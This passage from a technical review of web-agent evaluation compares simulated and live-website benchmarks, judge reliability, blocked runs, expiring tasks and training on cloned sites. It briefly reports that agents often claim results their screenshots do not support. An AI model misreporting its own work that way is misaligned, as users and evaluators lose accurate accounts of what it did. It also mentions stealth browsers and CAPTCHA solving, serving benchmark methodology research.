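The biggest difference from live websites is that the simulated site changes in larger steps. Version 4 of the encyclopedia represents Wikipedia from 2005 to 2022, and version 5 represents it from 2023. An agent that used the real site throughout would have met many small changes instead of one large one. *WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, 2016) also divides large changes into smaller ones, in order to repair broken tests. Its method works through the intermediate versions between two releases instead of comparing the releases directly.

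Site owners also often introduce a new design gradually, for example by showing it to some visitors first or by changing the product pages months before the checkout. In TimeWarp, all the pages of a site change together. This could make the test too hard, because each version differs from the last by years of changes, or too easy, because an agent never meets two designs of the same site in one task.

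The shared database has a similar drawback. It allows a fair comparison, but it excludes the changes to a site's rules that often accompany a redesign, such as a shop starting to require an account or no longer accepting a form of payment.

Ishmam and Marino give good reasons for not using real redesigns. Live sites take too long to change in important ways, and the correct answers may change in the meantime. Archived copies contain only the pages somebody saved, so most searches on them fail. Because TimeWarp's versions are interchangeable, a tester could also add intermediate ones, such as version 4 of the news site with only the search icon from version 5. This would show how much one small change lowers an agent's performance, and whether new code, a new look or a new workflow lowers it most.

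It is also unclear how well the results apply to stronger models. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks, spread across all six versions, but it had a human-checked plan for each task, and the sample plan in the published prompt ends with the correct answer. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it can use an unfamiliar design without help.

### SCAFFOLD's three stability tests

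*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller changes. Its agent turns successful runs into short reusable programs called skills, such as one that filters search results by price. Skills can become outdated, as recorded scripts can, so stability matters more for this agent than for one that starts each task from scratch.

They ran WebArena's tasks once under normal conditions and then under three others:

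- For latency, they added a random delay of up to three seconds before every action.
- For DOM shuffling, they randomly rearranged attributes such as element IDs and class names each time a page loaded.
- For drift, they repeated the same tasks seven days later.

The table compares SCAFFOLD with two other agents that store skills. All three use the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and each figure is the average percentage of tasks completed over three runs.

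| Agent | Clean | Latency | DOM shuffling | Seven days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 29.1 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.5 |
| SkillRL | 31.6 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.4 |

DOM shuffling tests only the shallowest kind of redesign. It can show whether an agent depends on attribute names, but not whether it can recognise a new look or follow a new workflow. SCAFFOLD's skills describe their targets in words, such as "the search input", and a small vision-language model finds the matching element on the current page. He, Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant with fixed selectors, which fell from 41.2% to 33.5% under shuffling, while the standard version fell from 42.7% to 40.6%. The two versions differ only in how they find elements, so this is good evidence that fixed selectors caused most of the variant's loss.

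Shuffling can also cause failures unrelated to the agent's ability, because a site's stylesheets and scripts often use IDs and class names, as do some of WebArena's automatic checks. *ReproBreak* confirms that a locator broke a test by first verifying that the updated test works on the new version, then restoring only the old locator. Similarly, a tester could rule out failures caused by the shuffling itself by first checking that a script known to complete the task still passes on the shuffled page.

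The latency test is harder to interpret. All three agents scored lower with a delay before their actions, even though a delay gives a page more time to load and should do no harm on a site that changes only when somebody acts. He, Zhang and colleagues attribute SCAFFOLD's smaller loss partly to checks that make a skill try again if it hasn't worked. Those checks could explain how SCAFFOLD recovers from errors, but not why a delay would cause them.

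The seven-day test is meant to detect drift, but nobody redesigns WebArena's containerised sites between runs. He, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these sites "drift little" and cite the small losses after seven days as confirmation. An agent could therefore pass the test and still fail after almost any real redesign.

The scores still fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Individual runs had a standard deviation of at most one point, so the difference between two averages of three runs should have a standard error of about 0.8 points or less. The losses of 2.6 and 2.7 points are too large to dismiss as variation between runs. Something other than a redesign must have changed, perhaps the load on the server or data left over from earlier runs.

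The repeat is therefore more useful as a control for the other two tests. If an agent loses 2.6 points when nobody has deliberately changed anything, we can't attribute all of a 4.4-point loss to shuffled attributes. Subtracting each agent's loss in the seven-day test leaves only 0.5 to 1.2 points attributable to latency and 0.8 to 1.8 to shuffling.

To deal with real drift, SCAFFOLD also withdraws any skill that succeeds in fewer than 60% of its last 20 uses and learns a replacement from new runs. He, Zhang and colleagues expect this to matter mainly on live websites, where its value is still unknown.

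Even on live sites, a week would be a short test, because only about 6% of stored routes would break in that time at the average rate estimated above from the scripts of Zhang and colleagues. To test drift without waiting for months, a tester could install a later release of the open-source software behind WebArena's sites, move the same data into it and run the old skills again. Real developers would have made the changes, but the tester would still control when they happened. Hammoudi tested recorded scripts on successive releases in much the same way.

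## What tests on live websites show, and their own weaknesses

The obvious way to check a simulated test is to compare its results with results on live websites, where people will use the agents. If the agents that cope best with simulated pop-ups also complete the most tasks on live shops, the simulation has measured something useful. But live scores have errors too, so when the two disagree, the live score may be the wrong one. Tasks expire, websites block agents, and testers can't check a live shop's database to see whether an order went through.

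### Online-Mind2Web

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted the scores that developers were reporting on WebVoyager, some of them close to 90%. They wrote a simple program that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so about half of the benchmark required almost no use of the websites it was meant to test.

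Online-Mind2Web, a harder live benchmark, starts from the Mind2Web tasks of 2023 but leaves out those that were ambiguous, no longer possible, or on sites with strong protection against bots. It has 300 tasks on 136 websites: 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from an earlier live version called Mind2Web-Live, and 75 new ones on busy sites. Tasks are easy if a person needs at most five steps (83 tasks), medium if six to ten (143), and hard if more than ten (74). The search program completed 22% of a sample of these tasks. It completed nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

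Six agents attempted all 300 tasks. Each run began on a specified website, and the agents had instructions not to use Google Search. At least two people judged each run from its screenshots and record of actions, and a third person settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues developed an automatic judge, WebJudge, and tried it with different language models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each judge counted as completed.

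| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |

Browser Use scored 30% here, although it had reported about 90% on WebVoyager (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *WebForge*). Both benchmarks use live websites, so none of that 60-point drop is a sim-to-real gap. It probably comes from the harder tasks, the ban on Google and the stricter judging. An agent's live score depends on which tasks a tester chooses and how the tester judges them, so there is no single live score for a simulation to predict.

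The step limits also differed. The three open-source agents (SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use) had 25 steps per task, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 had 50. Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. On tasks that take a person 11 steps or more, a limit of 25 leaves few steps for recovering from mistakes, so some of Operator's lead may come from its longer runs.

Most of Operator's failures had no obvious connection to disturbances on the page. Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of them, and navigation errors for another 19.6%. Xue and colleagues found that agents took more steps on the tasks they failed, and attribute this mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. But their error categories don't separate pop-ups or slow pages from other causes, so we can't compare these results with StressWeb's 20% loss from pop-ups.

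### How judges change the score

WebJudge first uses a language model to list the requirements stated in the task, such as a location and a price range. The model then rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and those that score at least 3 are kept. Finally, the model decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents often claim things that the screenshots don't support. WebVoyager's automatic judge does read the final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that such claims often led it to pass failed runs.

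WebJudge's scores depend heavily on which model it uses. With GPT-4o, it gave every agent a higher score than people did, and with o4-mini it gave every agent a lower one. The same Browser Use runs scored 40.1% with GPT-4o and 26.0% with o4-mini.

With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs on average. Its scores differed from theirs by only 3.8 points on average, because many of the wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs cancelled out. *StructAgent* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a similar judge built on another model. On 150 runs, that judge passed 7 that people had failed and failed 14 that people had passed, so its score was only 4.7 points too low despite 21 errors.

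These errors don't necessarily cancel when a tester compares two agents. Operator led Claude Computer Use 3.7 by 5.0 points when people graded them, but by 11.0 points when WebJudge graded them with o4-mini and 12.1 points with GPT-4o. The order can even reverse. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a vendor's leaderboard, lists results that the agent developer Yutori obtained for two Claude models. People scored Claude 4.0 at 61.0% and Claude 4.5 at 55.0%, while WebJudge scored them at 47.7% and 59.3%.

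A judge's rules can also penalise a correct result. WebJudge's instructions for Online-Mind2Web require an agent to use the site's sorting function when the task is to find the cheapest item, unless the page already displays every item. An agent would fail if it found the cheapest laptop by opening five pages of listings and comparing all the prices.

Müller, Browser Use's chief executive, argues in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that this problem grows as agents become more capable. He says agents now write code to extract data, and a judge that sees only screenshots treats the data as invented. His company therefore built its own judge and aligned it with human judgments. The argument is reasonable, but the company now grades the agent it sells. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that also examines the requests a page sends while the agent uses it, which can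 show whether a filter took effect. This judge agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three agents on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. The judge's developers reported this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

Sometimes the disagreement is about what counts as success. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents base their answers on what they have seen, includes a test on 45 random Online-Mind2Web tasks. The success rate was 43.1% by the usual standard, 41.3% if agents also had to visit the pages that held the necessary evidence, and 34.8% if they could claim nothing in their answers beyond that evidence.

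Simulated tests also have judging errors, which can distort a comparison with live sites. In a sample of WebArena runs that Xue and colleagues cite, people judged 55.1% of Claude 3.7's runs successful, but only 30.8% counted as successful under WebArena's official rules, a 24-point difference due to judging alone. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, people gave Claude Computer Use 3.7 a score of 56.3%. Compared with the 30.8%, that score would make the agent seem far better on live sites, but the two human-judged scores are almost equal. This match may be a coincidence, because the tasks and agent software differed.

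### Scores since 2025

The scores above are now out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web for an agent that used only screenshots, but did not describe the judge. The highest score on Steel's list in April was 97.0%, which Browser Use's cloud agent received from the company's own judge. The highest score listed as human-judged was 78.7%, for Yutori's agent Navigator. WebJudge gave the same agent 64.7%.

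An agent that scores 97% fails nine tasks out of 300. Müller blames his agent's few failures on ambiguous instructions and on websites that were unavailable or had changed. If he is right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best agents well, because the remaining failures depend more on the websites and the task list than on the agents.

Other set-ups score far lower. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran many models with the same two agent programs, and the best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 with SeeAct. The project's results page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists a second GPT-5 run at 32.0%, evidently with the other program, Browser Use, so the software around the model made a difference of about ten points.

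Published lists give different scores for the same agents. Steel gives TinyFish 90.0% and an agent called ABP 90.5%, while Müller gives them 81% and 86%, and neither explains the difference.

### Tasks that expire

Xue and colleagues reported that 47% of a random sample of 650 Mind2Web tasks were either invalid or had an outdated reference route. An agent that finds its own way may still complete a task with an outdated route, so the share of tasks that nobody could complete any more was probably well below 47%. Yuan and colleagues cite this result for a stronger claim, that nearly half of the original tasks became outdated within two years. Xue and colleagues don't state a period, although their paper appeared about two years after the original dataset.

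WebCanvas, the 2024 framework behind Mind2Web-Live, gives a lower estimate. Yuan and colleagues cite its finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. At a constant rate, about 23% would expire in two years (1 − 0.88²).

WebCanvas defines key nodes for each task, which are points that a successful run must reach, such as a particular web address or page element. For the laptop task, one key node might be the results page with price sorting switched on. An agent can take any route between the nodes, so a small redesign doesn't necessarily invalidate the task. Key nodes also make the task easier to maintain, because someone can check whether each address or element still exists without repeating the whole task. But Xue and colleagues warn that the nodes are sensitive to changes in a website, such as a new address for the results page. An outdated node can fail a correct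 run, as some of WebArena's checks can.

Online-Mind2Web's maintainers replace tasks instead, keeping the same website and a similar number of steps where they can. The dataset's page, *Online-Mind2Web*, records that they updated 36 tasks on 3 November 2025 that were no longer valid or involved sites with CAPTCHAs, and changed ten more by 2 January 2026. Scores from before and after these changes therefore come from lists that differ in 46 tasks, or 15%. Three of the 36 tasks had already needed an update in April 2025, so some sites seem to be harder to keep up with than others.

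Expired tasks also limit the score an agent can reach. If all 36 tasks had been impossible, a perfect agent tested on 2 November could have completed at most 264 of 300, or 88%. The same agent could have scored 100% the next day.

Some tasks, such as booking a hotel for a particular weekend, expire on a predictable date. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) leaves the dates in such tasks blank, and a script fills in suitable ones just before each test. People then judge the runs from video. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, well below the scores of nearly 90% that developers had reported on the original WebVoyager. Operator's results ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site, so adding or removing a few sites could change the average considerably.

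### Blocked runs

Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites with strong bot protection, so its scores measure how agents perform on sites that allow them access. Agents still get blocked, because some sites add protection after being chosen for the benchmark, as the November 2025 updates show.

An agent that meets a CAPTCHA usually has to solve it or give up. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues) tested people and agents on 20 types of puzzle. People scored 93.3% and the best agent scored 40.0%. Those results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. The tests also don't measure how often live sites present a CAPTCHA, and a site can refuse an agent without presenting one.

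How often websites block an agent depends on its browser and network as well as its behaviour. Müller says his company added "the stealthiest browser infrastructure", which may account for part of its score. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, Operator could run only in OpenAI's remote browser, while the Claude agents used a local copy of Chrome, so the agents may have visited from different places and seen different consent dialogs, prices or security checks. None of these benchmarks measures how much location alone affects the score.

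Testers also have to decide how to count a blocked run. This choice can affect a comparison of two agents on the same tasks if sites block one agent more often than the other.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked runs | 45 | 15 |
| Completed tasks | 180 | 189 |
| Score if blocked runs count as failures | 60% | 63% |
| Score if the tester drops blocked runs | 71% | 66% |

The ranking of agents A and B depends on whether blocked runs are counted. The score that includes them estimates how often a user will get what they asked for with this agent, browser and network. The score that excludes them estimates how well the agent uses sites that don't block it. This second score is easier to compare with a simulated score, because simulated sites rarely block agents, but it overstates the reliability a user will experience.

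Dropping blocked runs can also hide faults in the agent. If agent A reloads pages so quickly that shops mistake it for an attack, its behaviour caused the blocks and they should count against it. The blocked tasks may also be unusually hard, in which case agent A's 71% comes from an easier list than agent B's 66%. A fairer comparison would include only the tasks on which neither agent was blocked, and report the number of blocks separately. Müller claims that many companies also remove tasks they consider impossible before reporting a score, which raises the same questions.

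### Payments and other irreversible actions

Testers can't place hundreds of real orders and return them all, so live benchmarks tend to avoid tasks that end in a payment. In Müller's examples from Online-Mind2Web, the agent has to open a recipe's reviews, find jobs above a certain salary or find the cheapest holiday package, none of which requires a purchase.

Kazlauskas surveyed 45 tools in *Agentic Capability Report* and found only two, from Amazon and OpenAI, that let an agent pause for the user's approval and then complete a purchase. The report's scores start from what vendors' documents claim, with deductions for failures in hands-on tests, so they are a rough guide to what the tools can do.

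Live scores therefore provide little evidence about the most harmful mistakes, such as submitting an order twice after an error. A tester could intercept the final order before it reaches a live shop, but then the shop would never reply, and the test needs to cover how the agent responds to that reply. A simulated shop can accept the order, return an error and let the tester count the orders in its database. For actions like placing an order, a simulation may provide better evidence than any live test a tester can responsibly run.

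### Five points in a month

Suppose a developer tests one agent on 300 live tasks in April and a newer one in May. The older agent completes 180 tasks (60%) and the newer one completes 195 (65%). Many things other than a better agent could have produced this five-point gain.

| What may differ | How it could produce a gap of about five points |
|---|---|
| Chance | If the runs were independent, two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about one time in five |
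| Task list | If the maintainers replaced 36 impossible tasks and the newer agent completed 65% of the replacements, it gained 7.8 points |
| Blocked runs | If the tester dropped 23 blocked runs in May, 180 completed tasks would also give 65% |
| Judge | The judge in *StructAgent* scored agents 4.7 points lower than people did |
| Attempts per task | A customer quoted by OpenAI reported 95% success on the first attempt and 100% within three |
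| Agent software | GPT-5's score differed by ten points between two runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |

The developer would also need to know the step limits, the browser's type and location, whether the agents were logged in, and how the websites changed between tests. A shop may have fixed a slow page or begun a sale with extra pop-ups. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for another web benchmark, BrowseComp. It tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, so it says the newer model's score reflects "changes in the model, our search system, and state of the internet".

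If the older agent were tested again in May and now scored 63%, about three of the five points would probably come from changes in the websites or the test. This is only possible if the older agent is still available, and companies retire models. An agent with an open model makes a better long-term reference because the tester can keep an exact copy.

### Interleaved runs

A more direct remedy is to run both agents on the same day. For each task, the tester randomly chooses which agent goes first and starts the second soon after the first finishes. Both use the same type of browser, the same region and the same step limit, and each starts with fresh browser data. The judges don't know which agent produced which run. A checkout redesign or an outage at a shop that day will usually affect both agents.

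The tester can then compare the agents task by task. Suppose both complete 155 tasks, only the older agent completes 25, only the newer one completes 40, and neither completes the other 80. The scores are still 60% and 65%, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, compared with about 4 if the two agents' runs were independent. The five-point gap is still less than two standard errors, so even a well-run comparison may need several rounds. Running them on different days would also show whether the newer agent's lead depends on the state of the web on a particular day.

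This is feasible for most developers. In *WebCoach*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) estimated that one of their agents would need 82 hours to attempt WebVoyager's 643 tasks one after another. They finished in under 14 hours by running five groups of sites in parallel. Two agents of similar speed could finish 300 tasks each within a day.

The agents can still interfere with each other. If the first sends requests too quickly, the site may block the network address the second is about to use. The first may also reserve the last hotel room that meets the requirements. Using separate accounts and separate addresses in the same region avoids most of this, and the random order keeps the remaining interference from always harming the same agent.

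The same schedule would work for a single agent before and after training, or with and without a perturbation. WAREX already injected faults into live traffic in its WebVoyager tests. A tester could measure an agent's retention by alternating clean and faulty runs on the same live tasks. Ordinary changes to the websites would then affect both scores about equally.

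## Cloned and generated websites, and whether results carry over

Developers can avoid the limits of live tests by building simulated websites to stand in for live ones. People used to write each simulated site by hand, but a coding agent can now produce one in under two hours for a few dollars. Some developers claim that results from these sites carry over to the live web, and a few have tested part of that claim.

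### How developers build stand-ins

The most laborious method is to build website replicas by hand. REAL, the benchmark that Kara and colleagues used in their fault tests, consists of handmade replicas that are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result.

In *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), people record themselves using a website, and a coding agent turns the recordings into a working copy with its own server and a database of invented but consistent records. The copy of an email site, for example, contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm. People then review the copy and the coding agent corrects it, usually three to five times, until it behaves as the original did in the recordings. If nobody submitted a form twice while recording, the recordings don't show how the copy should respond when an agent does.

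*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, which uses a coding agent to do all the copying. The coding agent receives screenshots of a site, writes the pages, server and database, tries the result in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. This took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site, including the cost of generating tasks. Each task comes with a short program that checks whether a web agent has completed it.

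Four graduate students inspected a small sample of the results. Navigation and forms always worked, login worked 95% of the time and search 81%. The programs that check whether a task succeeded were right for only 76% of tasks, mostly because resetting the database could change its records. Chae and colleagues say that running these programs again detects and resolves the errors.

Other systems don't copy any particular site. WebForge, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, generates a new site for each task in four stages:

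- **Plan:** One language model drafts a task and a site to go with it, and a second model revises the draft.
- **Generate:** An agent studies real sites of the same type, collects real images and text, and writes the pages.
- **Refine:** Another agent repairs dead links, adds missing pages and inserts disturbances such as cookie banners, pop-ups and simulated network delays.
- **Validate:** A browser agent follows the planned solution on the finished site. The task enters the benchmark only if this produces the right answer within 50 steps.

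One of these tasks is to book a wedding venue. The agent has to compare a colour-coded price calendar with a chart of when the roses bloom, find the only suitable Saturday and book for 80 guests. If it chooses the wrong date, it still receives a confirmation code in the right format, but the benchmark counts that code as wrong, so the test can detect an agent that treats any confirmation as success.

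*INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates each website from a short description and a picture of an existing page's design. A language model writes eight to ten tasks, and the system derives the site's data and pages from them. It then tests and repairs only the functions that the tasks need. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that errors elsewhere don't matter, because agents learn only from the parts of a site that their tasks lead them to. This makes sense for training, but an agent that makes a mistake may reach untested parts of the site.

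### What the stand-ins leave out

| Stand-in | What it imitates | Where it stores changes | Main omissions and differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5 replicas | One site, from recordings of people using it | Server database | Advertisements, delays, layout and changing content differ from the original |
| VeriEnv | One site, from screenshots | Server database | No outside network; no payment or authentication in the software that checks tasks |
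| WebForge | Several sites of the same type | The agent's browser | No server, real-time data or simultaneous users |
| InfiniteWeb | The look of one page, plus a short description | The agent's browser | No logins or other users |

Where a site stores its data affects how it can fail. If a shop's server accepts an order for a laptop but returns an error, an agent may order a second one. A WebForge site has no server and keeps its basket and orders only in the browser, so it can't show an error for an order that a server has accepted. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such sites can't faithfully reproduce database transactions that the server may undo, or records that several people change at once. VeriEnv and the Fara-1.5 replicas do have servers, so a tester could recreate the duplicate order on them.

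Catalogue size also matters. WebForge's shops have tens to hundreds of products, and InfiniteWeb's instructions specify 10 to 20 records for main types such as products. An agent can find the cheapest of 15 laptops by reading the whole list, but among thousands it has to use the sort menu. More than half of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web came from using filters and sorting incorrectly or not at all, so tests with a small catalogue could miss one of the most common ways agents fail on live sites.

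VeriEnv's coding agent builds its clones from screenshots, which can't show that a price loads three seconds late or that a form rejects a phone number with spaces, so the agent has to invent this behaviour or leave it out. The screenshots also come from the 2023 Mind2Web dataset, so the clones may resemble designs that the live sites have since replaced.

VeriEnv's sites run without access to outside networks, so they can't load the advertising and tracking scripts that are common on live sites. REAL's replicas also load few scripts, which may be why delayed scripts hurt agents on the replicas but not on live sites.

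Most of these sites have no other users while the agent is working, so another customer can't book the last hotel room while the agent fills in the form, or change a shop's stock by buying something.

### Keeping only the tasks that work

Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 candidate tasks for WebForge, 60 for each combination of seven subject areas and three levels of difficulty. Of these, 934 (74%) passed validation. The pass rate was 89% for finding information but 64% for consumer transactions such as purchases and bookings, where an agent's mistakes could cost a user money.

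Some filtering is necessary, because if the "Book" button does nothing, every agent will fail regardless of its ability. But WebForge's validator is an AI agent that declares a task unsolvable if the same action fails three times in a row, so it may reject a task that a patient person could complete. For example, a button that works only after a slow script has loaded could fail this check, although an agent on a live site would only have to wait.

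Some irregularities pass the filter. In the wedding task, the booking form misread the date the validator entered and showed a venue price of $0. The validator noticed the error, corrected it and completed the booking, so the task stayed in the benchmark. If the validator hadn't recovered, the filter would have removed the task, along with a problem that people meet on live sites.

A small calculation shows how this can affect a robustness test. Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidate tasks run smoothly and 200 contain an awkward but passable obstacle. The validator completes 95% of the smooth tasks and half of the awkward ones, so the filter keeps 760 smooth and 100 awkward tasks. An agent completes 80% of smooth tasks and 30% of awkward ones, both before and after the filter.

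| | All candidates | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward tasks | 20% | 12% |
| Agent's score | 70% | 74% |
| Share of the agent's failures on awkward tasks | 47% | 32% |

The score rises by only four points, but the obstacles seem much less important. The real distortion could be greater, because the awkward tasks that remain are the ones an AI agent has already completed.

WebForge's refinement stage can also remove an obstacle directly. The first version of the wedding site used the browser's built-in alert box to report mistakes in the booking form. The box blocks the page until somebody closes it, which many agent programs can't do, so the refinement agent replaced it with red text beside the field. An agent that can't close alert boxes would pass WebForge's test but get stuck on a live site that uses them.

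In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues examined 500 websites that a language model had generated and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible at first, but checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%.

One type of defect they repair is contradictory information on different pages, which they fix by using the database's value throughout the site. By this standard, the laptop shop's outdated price of £349 would be a defect. Repairing it would make the site more consistent, but a tester could no longer find out whether an agent rechecks the price before buying.

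These repairs make sense for training, since an agent can't learn much from a task that nobody could complete. In a robustness test, the repairs need to come first. The developer can remove real defects from the clean site, then add disturbances and ask people to confirm that the tasks are still possible, as Bai and colleagues did with StressWeb. It would also help to keep some impossible tasks, where the right response is to report failure. Awadallah and colleagues deliberately include such tasks among those they generate for live sites, though they use them to train agents.

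### Three claims about carrying over

Developers who say that results carry over to live websites may mean that training on stand-ins makes an agent better on live sites, that stand-ins rank agents correctly, or that an agent's simulated score is close to its live success rate. Evidence for one claim can leave the others unproven, as these hypothetical scores show.

| | Stand-in | Live site |
|---|---|---|
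| Agent A | 80% | 50% |
| Agent B | 70% | 55% |
| Agent B after training on the stand-in | 90% | 65% |

Training on the simulated site raised agent B's live score by ten points. But before the training, agent A scored higher than B on the simulated site, although B did better on the live site. Every simulated score was also at least 15 points higher than the matching live score.

A stand-in can also rank agents correctly while giving the wrong success rates. If every live score were exactly 20 points below the simulated one, the ranking would still be correct. Simulated scores that are always within five points of the live ones would predict success rates well, but could still reverse the order of two agents that are three points apart.

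### Training on stand-ins

Awadallah and colleagues tested whether training a model on a replica of a website improves its performance on the real site. They built replicas of four sites from the WebVoyager benchmark: the recipe site Allrecipes, Apple's site, GitHub and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had an agent based on GPT-5.4 carry out tasks on the replicas, and used its runs to train Qwen3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters. The trained model then attempted WebVoyager's tasks on the four live sites. The baseline was the same model trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. The table gives the percentage of live tasks completed.

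| Live site | Baseline | With replica training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5 | 92.5 | 5.0 |
| Apple | 68.8 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Hugging Face | 59.5 | 73.0 | 13.5 |
| GitHub | 75.6 | 85.4 | 9.8 |
| Combined | 73.4 | 83.4 | 10.0 |

The model improved on all four sites. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so the combined scores probably cover about 170 tasks. If the runs were independent and the model attempted each task once, the standard error of the ten-point gain would be about 4.4 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

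The model with replica training was also trained on more examples than the baseline, so some of the improvement may come from extra training of any kind. A fairer baseline would be trained on the same number of extra examples from replicas of unrelated sites. If that model improved less on GitHub, we would know that the first model had learned something specific to GitHub from the GitHub replica.

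Awadallah and colleagues conclude from the gains that their replicas are reasonably faithful to the originals. This may be true of the menus and page layouts. If an agent learns where GitHub's search filters are by training on a replica, it can use that knowledge on the live site, even if the replica has none of the original's delays. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the replicas contain the disturbances that a robustness test needs.

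Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a better control. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks from InfiniteWeb's generated sites, giving partial credit for intermediate steps such as adding the right product to the basket. The model's average score on the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web rose with the number of training tasks.

| Training | Score on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| 200 InfiniteWeb tasks | 25.3% |
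| 400 InfiniteWeb tasks | 27.3% |
| 600 InfiniteWeb tasks | 28.7% |
| 600 tasks on sites made by Claude Code | 23.7% |

The last row shows that the choice of training sites matters and that practice alone can't explain the gain. With the same number of tasks and the same training method, sites made by Claude Code, a general coding agent, raised the score by only 0.7 points. Those sites were smaller, averaging 4.9 pages instead of 12.6, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found them less consistent. The comparison doesn't show whether size, consistency or realism explains the smaller gain.

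There is good reason to doubt that realism was the main cause, because the same training also raised the model's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop applications, from 24.5% to 31.4%. That gain of 6.9 points is larger than the 5.7-point gain on live websites, even though InfiniteWeb's sites don't closely resemble a media player or a photo editor. The training seems to have taught general habits. In one desktop task, the original model looked through part of a list of languages for Arabic and gave up after five steps. The trained model tried typing, scrolling and clearing the search field until it found the option. Training on sites quite unlike the live ones can therefore improve live scores.

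Chae and colleagues also found gains on Online-Mind2Web after training on clones of 97 other sites. They excluded tasks on sites that blocked agents, which left 220 of the 300 tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 29 of these before training and 45 after it. Llama-3.2-3B went from 25 to 54. But Llama also reached 53 after training on a collection of existing datasets instead of the clones, which Chae and colleagues attribute to overlap between those datasets and the benchmark. Qwen didn't benefit from that collection, so its gain is better evidence that training on the clones helps.

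All the models in these experiments were small, with at most nine billion parameters. A stronger model may already keep trying after a failed search and avoid repeating actions, so it might have less to learn from a simple simulated site.

### The comparison with robotics

Robots that learn in simulation often do worse in the real world, because a simulator only approximates friction, weight and contact. Chae and colleagues argue that this gap is much smaller for websites if the copy faithfully reproduces the original's functions and the way its state changes.

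A second copy of a website's program, with the same data, can behave exactly like the original. WebArena's sites have this advantage because their programs are open source. But the developers of a clone don't usually have the original's program. VeriEnv's coding agent works from screenshots, so it has to guess how the server responds to a repeated order or an expired session. Requiring a faithful copy therefore assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved.

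They also cloned particular sites from WebArena, trained agents on the clones and used the original WebArena sites as proxies for real services. The agents improved over successive rounds of training, which shows that training on a copy of a simulated site can help on that simulated site. This experiment doesn't measure the gap on the live web either, because the WebArena sites were themselves simulated, with no advertisements, blocked visits or redesigns between runs.

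Chae and colleagues tested agents on live sites using Online-Mind2Web, but they deliberately excluded the benchmark's sites from the set they cloned, so no agent practised on a clone and then used the live original. The test measured whether skills carry over to unfamiliar websites. They did not compare the size of the gap between simulated and live websites with the equivalent gap in robotics in either experiment.

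Other work has the same limitation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that their training carries over to WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, which are all simulated. The suite that DarwinX calls "real" is simulated too.

### Ranking agents

Yuan and colleagues support WebForge's ranking of agents by comparing it with the Browser Use Benchmark, a set of 100 hard tasks. They write that both rank Gemini-3-Pro first and Claude-4.5-Sonnet second, with an OpenAI model below them. They say a formal study of the correlation between benchmarks is beyond the scope of their work.

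If every order were equally likely, two tests would rank three models the same way by chance one time in six. But the third model was GPT-5.2 on WebForge and GPT-5 on the other benchmark. We can't assume that these two would score alike, since on WebForge the smaller GPT-5-Mini slightly outscored GPT-5.2, with 60.4% against 59.5%. Only two models were in both tests, and the tests would rank those two the same way by chance half the time.

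The choice of models also makes the agreement look neater than it is. On WebForge, GPT-5.2 ranked sixth of the ten models that received screenshots, and Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5-Mini ranked between it and Claude-4.5-Sonnet. A better test would compare how all these models rank on both benchmarks.

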